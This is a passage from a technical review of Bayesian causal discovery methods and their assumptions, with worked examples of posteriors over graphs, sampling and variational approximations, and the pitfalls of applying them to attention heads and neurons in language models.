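In this example, three components have the order A, B, C, and the log Bayes factor for A → B is 3, as in the calculation above. The table gives invented log marginal likelihoods for each possible set of parents of C, relative to the best set. To get the posterior with a uniform prior, the analyst exponentiates these values and divides each result by the sum of the results, 1.368.

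| Parents of C | Relative log marginal likelihood | Exponentiated | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 0.000000002 | about 0 |
| A | −12 | 0.000006 | 0.000004 |
| B | −1 | 0.368 | 0.27 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

The inclusion probability of A → B is e³ / (1 + e³) = 20.1 / 21.1, or about 0.95. For A → C it is the sum of the probabilities in the second and fourth rows, about 0.73. The edge B → C is almost certain.

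There are eight possible graphs, and the probability of each is B's result multiplied by C's. Four of them share nearly all the probability:

| Graph | Calculation | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| A → B, A → C, B → C | 0.953 × 0.731 | 0.70 |
| A → B, B → C | 0.953 × 0.269 | 0.26 |
| A → C, B → C | 0.047 × 0.731 | 0.03 |
| B → C only | 0.047 × 0.269 | 0.01 |

So the data leave some doubt about whether A affects C directly, but much less about whether A affects C at all, because the first three graphs each contain a path from A to C and their probabilities add up to about 0.99. Large graphs have too many possible paths for this sum to be practical. Friedman and Koller instead sample a parent set for each component according to its posterior probability, combine these into a graph, and repeat. The share of sampled graphs with a path from A to C estimates the probability that one exists.

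An analyst who expected fewer edges might instead give each a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1 against. The probability of A → B then falls to (20.1 / 9) / (1 + 20.1 / 9), or 0.69. For C, the set containing A and B has one more edge than the set containing only B, so its weight relative to that set falls by a factor of 9. The probability of A → C drops from 0.73 to 0.23. The leading graph is now A → B → C, with probability 0.53, and the previous leader has 0.16. Although the likelihoods have not changed, a paper that reported only the top graph would reverse its conclusion about the direct edge A → C.

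### Sampling over orders

Exact calculation becomes impractical when the order is unknown or there are too many parent sets to score. Friedman and Koller's answer to an unknown order is to sample orders instead of graphs. *Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks of Moderate Size by Efficient Sampling* (2015) describes the procedure as an application of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general way of drawing samples from a distribution known only up to a constant:

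1. Choose any starting order. For each component, add up the prior-weighted scores of the parent sets that the order allows, and multiply the totals together. With equal priors on orders, the product is proportional to the order's posterior probability.
2. Propose a small change, such as swapping two components, and compute the product for the new order.
3. Move to the new order if its product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
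4. Repeat many times and discard the early orders, which depend on the starting point.
5. Compute the edge inclusion probabilities exactly for each remaining order and average them.

There are far fewer orders than graphs, and similar orders tend to have similar probabilities. Friedman and Koller report that separate runs over orders converged to the same edge probabilities, while runs over graphs often gave very different ones. *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) warns that a sampler over orders can still get trapped in a region of locally high probability.

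The method also changes the prior over graphs. *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012) points out that the resulting prior isn't uniform and can differ between graphs that observational data cannot tell apart. For example, the graph with edges B → A and B → C fits two orders (B, A, C and B, C, A), while A → B → C fits only one. If all orders are equally likely a priori, and so are all the graphs within each order, the first graph has twice the prior probability of the second, and no amount of observational data will correct the imbalance.

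Neither problem arises when the layers fix the order, since steps 2 to 4 are then unnecessary.

### Variational methods

A variational method picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and adjusts their parameters to bring one as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound, which doesn't involve the posterior's denominator, so the method doesn't need to compute it.

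*BCD Nets* (Cundy, Grover and Ermon, 2021) applies this to linear models with Gaussian noise. It writes the matrix of edge strengths as W = PLPᵀ. The permutation P assigns a variable to each position in an ordering, and L holds the edge strengths between positions, with zeros wherever an edge would run backwards, so every combination of L and P gives an acyclic graph. At each training step, the method draws L and the noise levels, uses a neural network to draw P given those values, and takes a gradient step to improve the evidence lower bound. Because permutations are discrete, the method computes the gradient using a smooth approximation to P.

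In simulations with 64 variables and only 100 observations, graphs drawn from the BCD Nets posterior had on average 59 missing, extra or reversed edges, compared with 205 for a method that returns a single best-fitting graph. On one graphics processor, BCD Nets took 50 minutes for 8 variables and 15 hours for 128. GADGET, a Monte Carlo method, took 40 minutes and 20 hours for the same numbers of variables and was about as accurate. GADGET looked worse in an earlier version of the comparison because Cundy and colleagues stopped it after 50,000 steps instead of 300,000. An analyst using a Monte Carlo method may have no clear sign that a run was too short.

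DiBS does not need a formula for the marginal likelihood, so its edges can represent nonlinear effects. Lorch and colleagues give each variable i two vectors, uᵢ and vᵢ, and set the probability of an edge from i to j to σ(α uᵢ·vⱼ). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how sharply. The prior penalizes vectors that would produce loops. The algorithm starts with several random settings of all the vectors, called particles, and moves each towards higher posterior probability. A repulsive term pushes the particles apart so that they don't all converge to the same values.

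Zinage's SVI-DAG orders the variables by assigning each a number and sorting them. Each possible edge also has an on-off switch, which takes effect only if the edge agrees with the order. A neural network called a normalising flow sets the switch probabilities jointly, so the edges can depend on one another. For example, suppose C has exactly one parent and the data support A and B equally. Each edge then has an inclusion probability of 0.5. A method that treats the edges as independent would assign a probability of 0.25 to C having both parents and 0.25 to it having neither, although the true posterior rules out both cases.

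Zinage tested SVI-DAG on a protein dataset with 11 variables and on simulated graphs with 25 and 50. On the protein data, it took 134 seconds, compared with 151 for BCD Nets and 5.6 for DiBS. A separate test used linear graphs with 10 variables, small enough to list every graph in the true equivalence class. On average, SVI-DAG gave some probability to only 6% of these graphs. Without the flow, it gave probability to none of them. Such a method might still estimate individual edges reasonably well, but its list of the most probable graphs would be unreliable.

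Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared five methods, including DiBS and BCD Nets, with exact posteriors on five variables. When there were about as many observations as variables, the usual scores, such as the average number of wrong edges, did not reflect how close a method came to the exact posterior, and the exact posterior sometimes scored worse than the approximations. The scores became more informative with many more observations. The 59 wrong edges from BCD Nets are therefore good evidence that its graphs were closer to the truth than the single best-fitting graph, but much weaker evidence that its probabilities were right.

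### Working from total effects

Han and colleagues reduce the computation by summarising the data first. Their method, IBCD, uses the interventions to estimate the total effect of every variable on every other, then looks for the direct effects that would explain these total effects. In a linear model, each path from A to C contributes the product of its edge strengths, and the total effect of A on C is the sum of these products. If A → B has strength 0.5, B → C has 0.8 and A → C has 0.2, the total effect of A on C is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. In matrix form, the total effects R and direct effects G satisfy R = (I − G)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

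The likelihood compares the measured total effects with those that a proposed G would produce, allowing for correlated measurement errors. The prior, set partly from the data, concentrates most edge strengths near zero but allows a few to be large. A gradient-based sampler then draws many versions of G from the posterior. An edge's reported inclusion probability is the share of draws in which its absolute strength exceeds a small cutoff.

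IBCD is the only method here that has been tested on interventional data with hundreds of variables. Han and colleagues simulated graphs with 50 to 500 variables and analysed a dataset of 521 genes. The largest simulations took 46 minutes on three high-end graphics processors. In the simulations, the method's inclusion probabilities tended to be too low, but the data came from the kind of linear model it assumes.

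| Method | Data in the tests | Largest test described | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADGET | Observational | 128 variables | 20 hours at 128 variables |
| BCD Nets | Observational | 128 variables | 15 hours at 128 variables |
| DiBS | Observational | 50 variables, by Zinage | 5.6 seconds at 11 variables |
| SVI-DAG | Observational | 50 variables | 134 seconds at 11 variables |
| IBCD | Interventional | 521 genes | 46 minutes at 500 variables |

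The times come from three different hardware set-ups, so only GADGET with BCD Nets, and DiBS with SVI-DAG, are directly comparable.

The approach suits patching, which also measures total effects. Patching each of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small once per prompt, and recording all later activations, would give every total effect, while path patching every edge between them would take about 11,300 interventions per prompt. But this saving depends on linearity, and the heads that Wang and colleagues traced to the name movers work by changing where the name movers attend. The effect of that change depends on the rest of the sentence, so a single edge strength describes it poorly.

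### How far this is from a language model

A coarse graph of GPT-2 small, with one node for each attention head and MLP layer, has 156 nodes. This is slightly more than in the largest test of BCD Nets and well below the number in the largest test of IBCD. Giving each component a separate node for every token position in a 15-token sentence would raise the count to 2,340. A graph of single MLP neurons would have 36,864 nodes, and even with a limit of three parents per node, each neuron in the last layer would have over 6 trillion possible parent sets.

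The kind of data is a bigger difference. Apart from simulations, the tests of BCD Nets, SVI-DAG and IBCD used protein and gene data, where noise is plentiful and each variable is a single number. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg made an early attempt on neural networks in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018). They trained autoencoders, which compress data into a smaller code and reconstruct it, to extract recognisable concepts from an image classifier's activations. They then built a Bayesian causal model with those concepts as variables and used it to find which concepts most influenced the classification. No later paper seems to report a posterior over graphs of a network's own components.

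An analyst who wants a posterior today can avoid most of the approximate methods by choosing a small set of components. Twelve heads from twelve different layers have 2⁶⁶ possible graphs, but with a modular prior, 4,095 scores determine the exact posterior over all of them, with no limit on the number of parents per head. However, the graph then omits the other 144 heads and MLP layers, any of which might influence several of the twelve at once.

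## Assumptions behind the posterior

An exact posterior over twelve heads can still be wrong, because it is computed from an assumed likelihood. Besides causal faithfulness, the posterior depends on six assumptions about the network and the data, and a language model clearly satisfies only the first.

| Assumption | Does a network satisfy it? | Sign of a violation | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
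| No cycles and a known order | Yes, within one forward pass | A patch changes a component that should come earlier | A separate node for each generation step |
| No unmeasured common causes | Rarely, if only some components are nodes | Patching the source of an edge has no effect on its target | More nodes, and patched runs |
| The right variables | Usually unknown | Conclusions change with the type of node | Repeating the analysis with another type |
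| A correct noise model | Roughly at best | Prediction errors vary with the parents' values | Estimated noise levels, nonlinear mechanisms |
| Patched activations in the normal range | Often not | The effect vanishes when later neurons keep to their usual ranges | Dropping or limiting such patches |
| Independent prompts | Not if prompts share templates | Prediction errors cluster by template | More templates |

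### Cycles and order

The layer order rules out cycles within a single forward pass, but a model generates text over many passes, appending each new token to the input before the next pass. A head in layer 9 can contribute to the output "Mary", and a head in layer 2 can then process "Mary" in the next pass. If each head has one node for the whole text, the graph needs an arrow from layer 9 back to layer 2, which can complete a cycle. Giving every component a separate node for each pass prevents these cycles, because no pass influences an earlier one. But the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small then become 7,800 nodes over 50 generated tokens. Each generated token should also be a node, since a late layer can affect an earlier layer in the next pass only through that token.

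Merging components can create cycles even within one pass, and Geiger and colleagues note that simplifying a causal model generally creates them. Suppose an analyst merges a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9 into one "name detector". If a head in layer 6 reads from the layer 3 head and feeds the layer 9 head, arrows run both ways between the layer 6 head and the detector. The candidate graphs exclude cycles, so the analyst has to keep the heads in layers 3 and 9 as separate nodes.

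### Unmeasured common causes

Causal sufficiency means that the variables in a graph have no unmeasured common causes. A graph of twelve heads almost certainly fails this condition because it omits components that influence more than one of them. The prompt is another common cause, since it influences all twelve.

Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026), in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, studied linear models with Gaussian noise in which one hidden variable adds to two observed variables that have no edge between them. The likelihood starts to favour a false edge between them once their partial correlation (the correlation left after accounting for known parents) exceeds about √(log N / N), where N is the number of runs. This threshold is 0.21 for 100 runs, 0.083 for 1,000 and 0.030 for 10,000.

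More data therefore makes the error worse. If a hidden component leaves a partial correlation of 0.1, their condition implies odds of about 6 to 1 against the false edge after 100 runs and 5 to 1 in favour after 1,000. After 10,000 runs, the log Bayes factor is about 46, which makes the false edge practically certain.

One hidden component can also produce several false edges. Suppose P influences A, and an omitted component H influences both A and C:

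A = P + H + noise, C = H + noise,

where P, H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best linear prediction of C from A and P is 0.5A − 0.5P. Given enough runs, the posterior will support an edge from A to C and a negative edge from P to C, although neither exists.

Hidden common causes can remain when the nodes are learned features. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The approximation leaves an error term, which can carry information that several later features use. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) states that causal sufficiency holds only approximately, both because of this error and because the residual stream carries contributions from components outside the graph. It does not claim to recover a complete causal graph. In *Language Model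 Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues allow the error term to be a separate node in a circuit, which accounts for its influence but doesn't explain what it contains.

An experimenter with access to a network can test individual edges, although Ghosh and colleagues describe causal sufficiency as untestable in practice. Suppose an apparent edge from A to C might instead reflect a hidden common cause, H. Patching A with values from unrelated prompts breaks its link to H, so if C then stops varying with A, the edge was false. The analyst should not simply pool these runs with the ordinary ones, because the pooled data can still support the false edge. For example, suppose C has a slope of 0.5 on A in 500 ordinary runs and a slope of 0 in 500 patched runs. If A has the same spread in both sets, the pooled slope is 0.25. With unit variances, the log Bayes factor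 for the false edge is still about 28. When a hidden common cause is likely, the evidence about an edge should come only from runs in which the experimenter patched its source.

### The right variables

A graph of attention heads and a graph of features can both be correct and still differ on whether an edge exists. Suppose one head copies a name and also encodes its position, and component C uses only the position. The head-level graph then has an edge from the head to C, while the feature-level graph has an edge to C from the position feature but not from the name feature.

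Arora and colleagues show that the choice of variables can greatly change a circuit's size. An MLP layer computes the activations of many neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did about as well as learned features. A prior that expects 100 edges could therefore be reasonable for one set of variables and badly wrong for another.

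*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out a trade-off between neurons and features. The architecture fixes the neurons, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Features may be easier to interpret, but they depend on how the interpreter trained the dictionary, so the book treats feature graphs as hypotheses about the computation. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns a directed acyclic graph over such features and also says its graphs should be treated as partial evidence.

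Features also overlap, which makes them hard to patch one at a time. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) bounds the resulting error using the squared inner products between feature directions. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.3, raising the first feature by 10 raises the reading of the second by 3. A later component that depends only on the second feature will then seem to depend on the first. Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by penalising it while fine-tuning a dictionary, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around that dictionary. Accuracy on maths problems did not differ significantly, but a graph of the fine-tuned model may not accurately describe the original.

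Comparing marginal likelihoods can't show which set of variables is right, because graphs over different variables, such as heads and features, assign probabilities to different data. The analyst can repeat the analysis with a second set of variables and check which conclusions still hold, such as whether any signal reaches C from a given layer.

### What the noise stands for

The forward pass contains no noise, so the noise in the likelihood represents the prompt, the omitted components and any error in approximating the mechanisms. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* notes that attention, normalisation and activation functions all make a strictly linear account wrong. It still uses linear regression to find which features depend on which, because this takes little compute.

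The exact shape of the noise distribution may be a lesser concern. In *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under General Error Distributions*, Chaudhuri, Bhattacharya and Ni (2025) deliberately assume Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, but allow the real noise to have many other symmetric shapes. They prove that the posterior still concentrates on the true graph, or on the graphs that observational data can't distinguish from it. But the proof requires linear effects and independent noise terms. If a component is missing from the graph, the noise terms of everything it influences become correlated, which brings back the problem of unmeasured common causes.

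Getting the noise level wrong can cause serious errors even in a single regression. Suppose there are 100 runs with Σa² = 100, no edge between A and B, and a prior on the edge strength with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise variance is really 4 and the analyst assumes 1, the Bayes factor will favour the nonexistent edge in about 28% of datasets, compared with about 7% under the correct variance.

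Plotting a component's prediction errors against its parents' values can reveal these problems. A curve suggests a nonlinear mechanism, and a changing spread means a single noise level is wrong. Adding more components to the graph explains more of the variation, but if the graph includes everything that determines a component, no noise remains and the usual likelihood, which assumes noise, no longer applies.

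### Patches outside the normal range

Patching can put a network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, even when every patched value comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that, on ordinary prompts, a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first value from a run with (1, 0) and the second from a run with (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. Their proof covers almost any shape of region that ordinary activations might occupy. They also measured such departures from ordinary states in real models under three common intervention methods.

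A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a route that the model never normally uses. In one of their examples, a neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is silent on every natural input. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class B. Adding the average difference between classes A and B changes it to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron's activation becomes 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only because of this neuron, which plays no part when the network recognises real members of class A.

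A patched run that pushes activations outside their normal range is misleading evidence for a posterior. The network's functions don't change outside that range, but the analyst's simplified mechanisms may describe them well only inside it. The run can therefore raise the probability of an edge that has no role in normal behaviour. Other components can also distort patched runs by compensating for the patch.

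One safeguard is to discard patches that are too far from normal activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds 2. This distance accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The default threshold looks too strict for all but very small components, since a typical draw from a 64-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 8.

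Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether a successful patch worked through a genuine pathway. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 small. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful patches had depended on them. They scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a pronoun task, two measures based on nearby natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the model and task.

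Their alternative test reruns the patched model while keeping each MLP neuron after the patch within the range seen in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, the patch probably relied on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

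In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons. The share was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but there the researchers had trained the intervention to succeed without using the directions that normally carry the signal. Ordinary patching may therefore be safer than the planted pathways suggest, although the test could have missed abnormal combinations.

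### Prompts from the same template

The likelihood treats every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Researchers often generate prompts by inserting names and places into a few sentence templates, so many of their runs are nearly identical.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a standard correction for clustered data, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

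where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 prompts from 10 templates and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. For estimating a mean, the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

A log Bayes factor grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so ignoring the templates can inflate it about thirtyfold. A reported value of 30 means odds of about ten trillion to one. Dividing it by 30.7 to correct for this inflation gives about 1, or odds of less than 3 to 1.

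The inflation for a particular edge may be smaller. For the slope of C on A, ρ is the product of the within-template correlations of A's activation and C's noise. If A hardly varies within a template and C's noise has a correlation of 0.3, the factor stays near 30. If both correlations are 0.3, ρ is 0.09 and the factor is about 10.

Generating more prompts from the same 10 templates hardly helps, because even a million would have an effective sample size of only 33.3 for the mean. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates, with the same ρ, would raise the effective sample size to about 455.

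*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that ordinary standard errors and naive bootstraps (repeated analyses of resampled data) are unreliable when questions come in groups, and recommends standard errors that account for the groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated benchmark scores with grouped questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The equivalent for a posterior over graphs is to give each template its own shift in every component's mechanism. Dividing the log-likelihood by the design effect is a cruder alternative.

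### When every candidate graph is wrong

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) illustrates what a posterior does when no candidate is right. Its example is a fair coin, with one theory that it lands heads 40% of the time and another that it does so 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 520 of 1,000 tosses land heads, the odds for the 60% theory are 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1.

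Both theories are equally wrong, so a sensible answer would give each a probability of about one half. But in 73% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, one of them gets a probability above 0.99. With a million tosses, this happens in more than 99% of datasets.

When the analyst limits the number of parents, the posterior can strongly favor one incomplete graph over another that is equally good. Suppose C = A + B + noise, where all three terms are independent and have variance 1, but the analyst allows C only one parent. If the likelihood uses a noise variance of 2 to cover what one parent leaves unexplained, one of A and B will have a posterior probability above 0.99 in about 87% of datasets with 1,000 runs, and which one it is depends on chance.

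Even if every candidate graph is wrong, the posterior eventually concentrates on the least wrong one. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of activations to the closest distribution that a graph allows. With each run, the log odds in favor of the graph with the smaller D grow on average by the difference between the two graphs' D values. Two graphs with D values of 0.28 and 0.30 fit about equally poorly, but after 1,000 runs the expected log odds in favor of the first are 20, or odds of about 500 million to 1.

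The posterior can also become nearly certain of a worse candidate before there is enough data to favour the better one. When Yang and Zhu compared theories of 42% and 60% for a fair coin, the worse theory got a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. With very large sets of candidates, the posterior may never settle on the best one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a result in which the posterior stays on bad models forever, although the model it favours keeps changing.

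Such overconfidence occurs in real research. Yang and Zhu note that biologists who infer evolutionary trees often print a branch's probability only when it is below 100%, because most estimates are 100%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports a similar concentration of probability on a single model in macroeconomics and neuroscience, even where other measures of fit differed little between models.

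Theorems that a posterior concentrates on the truth assume that the true graph is a candidate, so they don't remove this worry. In the linear model of Lungu and colleagues, a graph that lacks a real edge loses probability exponentially because its D is positive, while the true graph's D is zero. The theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues allows the wrong noise shape but still requires a true linear graph. When no candidate is right, the graph with the lowest D comes to dominate the posterior in much the same way, so a probability of 0.999 doesn't show whether the true graph was a candidate. The usual benchmarks don't help either, since Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues made sure that their simulated data contained no hidden causes and matched the models under test.

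Because the layer order is known, the analyst can check the model by fitting the graph that contains all permitted edges and using it to predict new patched runs. Every candidate is a subgraph of this full graph. If the full graph predicts badly despite ample data, the cause must be the choice of components, the mechanisms or the noise model, since no edge between the chosen components is missing, and a posterior over edges cannot correct any of those three.

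## When effects cancel or components determine one another

The previous section's table of assumptions left out causal faithfulness, which can fail in two ways inside a network. A component's effects along different paths can cancel, or one component's value can track another's so closely that the data can't separate their effects.

### The assumption and a violation

The formal definition uses d-separation, a rule for finding which variables a graph implies are independent. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them.

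Variables that S d-separates are independent given S, as long as the graph has no hidden common causes. Causal faithfulness is the converse. As Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, define it, the data contain no independences beyond those the graph requires:

X and Y are independent given S ⇒ S d-separates X and Y.

For a violation, let A, N_B and N_C be independent with variance 1, and let

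B = A + N_B,
C = 0.5A − 0.5B + N_C.

A causes C directly, with strength 0.5. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

C = 0.5A − 0.5(A + N_B) + N_C = −0.5N_B + N_C.

A cancels out of the expression for C, so the covariance of A and C is zero. The total effect of A on C is also zero because C keeps the same value in every run, even though patching A changes B.

A method that isn't given the order of the variables will draw the wrong graph. The only independence in these data is between A and C, and it disappears after conditioning on B (their partial correlation given B is 0.33), as the graph A → B ← C requires. The PC algorithm, a standard method that removes and orients edges by testing for independence, would therefore wrongly orient the edge from C to B. A Bayesian analysis that allows any order and any noise levels would favour the same wrong graph. That graph fits the data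 perfectly with one edge fewer than the true graph, so the odds in its favour grow roughly as √n with n runs.

### What the layer order changes

In a network, C comes after B, which rules that graph out. Uhler and colleagues point out that a known order reduces the problem to ordinary estimation, so causal faithfulness is no longer an issue. The analyst regresses each component on all its predecessors and checks which coefficients differ from zero. Regressing C on A and B gives coefficients of about 0.5 and −0.5, which recovers the cancelled edge. With 1,000 runs and a prior standard deviation of 1 on edge strengths, the log Bayes factor in favour of A → C is about 59.

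This approach still needs an assumption, but a weaker one called causal minimality, which requires each parent to make some difference to its child when the other parents stay fixed. The example meets this condition because A changes C whenever B is held constant. An experimenter could confirm the edge from A to C by patching both A and B. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) builds a general method on such joint interventions.

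An analyst can lose this advantage before computing any posterior. Suppose the analyst patches every head in turn and keeps the twelve with the largest total effects on C. A has no total effect on C, so it is left out and becomes a hidden common cause of B and C. The estimated strength of B → C then shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25. Limiting each component to one parent causes the same error, because B alone predicts C better than A alone. Analysts should therefore select components by their direct effects as well as their total effects.

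### When one component follows another

The regression works only if B has some variation of its own. If s is the standard deviation of N_B, the part of A's variance that B leaves unexplained is

v = s² / (1 + s²),

and the standard error of the coefficient from A to C is 1/√(nv) when N_C has variance 1.

| Standard deviation of B's own variation | Standard error with 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.045 |
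|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | about 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | about 5 million |
| 0 | undefined | no number is enough |

The true coefficient of 0.5 is 11 standard errors from zero in the first row but only 1.6 in the second, too few for most analysts to count as a detection.

The posterior can strongly favor a wrong parent set, which is worse than showing uncertainty. This happens in the second row with 1,000 runs, a uniform prior over C's four possible parent sets and the same prior on edge strengths as before. If the sample variances and covariances match their true values, the posterior gives a probability of 0.92 to C having no parents. The edge A → C gets 0.05, although it exists with a strength of 0.5. The two effects cancel so nearly that including both parents hardly improves the fit, and the penalty for unknown edge strengths outweighs the improvement. C's true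 parents become as probable as no parents only after about 5,000 runs.

In the deterministic limit, B equals A. If C = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise, C is then A plus noise, and the analyst can estimate only the sum of the two coefficients. With a uniform prior and a very large number of runs, the posterior probabilities are 0.34 for A as the only parent, 0.34 for B and 0.31 for both. If each edge has a prior probability of 0.1 instead, they become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. More runs won't change either set of figures, so the choice between the parents depends on the prior. The analyst should report the two edges together, because it is certain that C has at least one of A and B as a parent. Reported separately, each edge would have an inclusion probability of about 0.66 under the uniform prior, which would suggest moderate doubt about both.

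The components of a neural network come close to determining one another because every activation is a function of the input. A component's own variation is therefore only the part that the other components in the graph don't explain. Adding components to the graph removes hidden common causes but also leaves each component with less variation of its own.

A nonlinear relationship between two components can hide the fact that one determines the other. Suppose B is a neuron that computes max(0, A), and A has a standard normal distribution. A determines B completely, yet a linear regression of C on both easily separates their effects, with a standard error of 0.06 for A's coefficient after 1,000 runs. But C = 0.5A − 0.5B is also a function of A alone, equal to 0.5A when A is negative and 0 otherwise. A graph without the edge from B fits just as well if it allows nonlinear mechanisms, so the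 data favour B → C only because the analyst assumed linear ones.

Running the same prompt again adds no information, because it produces the same activations. A dataset of 100 distinct prompts therefore contains at most 100 distinct rows, however many runs it includes. GPT-2 small's last MLP layer has 155 predecessors, so many combinations of their coefficients fit those rows perfectly.

Determinism can also conceal an unmeasured common cause. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which Z influences X, X influences Y, and an unmeasured variable U influences both X and Y. Normally, Z and Y remain dependent given X, which reveals U. But if X is almost an invertible function of U, knowing X amounts to knowing U, and the dependence nearly vanishes. An analyst who assumed causal faithfulness would then conclude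 that X and Y had no unmeasured common cause, even if U strongly influenced both. In a network, X could be a head that passes on the output of an omitted earlier head almost unchanged.

### Strong faithfulness

Near-cancellation can also mislead an analysis. If the effect of B on C is −0.47 instead of −0.5, A has a total effect of 0.03 on C and the correlation between them is 0.027. Causal faithfulness now holds, but with 1,000 runs the standard error of a correlation is about 0.032, so a test will usually fail to detect the dependence.

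Strong faithfulness rules out such cases by requiring the partial correlation of X and Y given S to exceed a chosen λ between 0 and 1 in absolute value whenever S does not d-separate them. Uhler and colleagues explain that, when the number of variables is fixed, the PC algorithm needs this condition with λ of about 1/√n to be reliable, where n is the number of runs. A λ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to about 10,000 runs.

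They simulated linear models with Gaussian noise on random graphs of 10 variables, with two neighbours per variable on average and each edge strength drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. About 70% of the models violated the condition at λ = 0.001, about 90% at λ = 0.01, and nearly 100% at λ = 0.1. Violations were more common in denser graphs.

They also proved lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. For 10 variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give these values:

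| Shape of the graph | Minimum share of models that violate strong faithfulness |
|---|---|
| A tree, with one route between any two variables | 9% |
| A single ring (with arrows that don't form a loop) | 37% |
| One source and one target, joined by eight parallel routes | over 99.99% |

Weak edges cause only some of the violations. When Uhler and colleagues excluded edge strengths close to zero, far fewer trees violated the condition, but graphs with parallel routes violated it almost as often as before, because strong effects can also cancel each other. A transformer resembles the graphs with parallel routes, since an early head can affect the output through dozens of later components.

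These results count against methods that must infer the causal order from independences. An analyst who knows the layer order needs only the direct effects to be detectable, but the results are still a reason not to discard components for having small total effects.

### An experiment with five variables

In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the difficulty persists when effects are nonlinear and neural networks estimate them. They generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables. They computed each variable by applying a small, randomly initialised neural network to its parents and adding Gaussian noise.

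To remove other sources of error, they trained separate networks for every variable and every possible set of parents, used the same architecture that had generated the data, and averaged over three training runs. They then scored every possible graph, so the search couldn't miss the best one. They counted a result as correct if it fell in the true graph's equivalence class, since the members of that class can't be distinguished using observational data.

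The method recovered 6 of the 90 graphs with 80 observations per dataset, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Even at 8,000, its answers contained almost two edge errors on average, while the true equivalence classes had about 8.4 edges. In 10 datasets examined more closely, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs with 800 observations, and 1.3 with 8,000, scored significantly better than the true graph.

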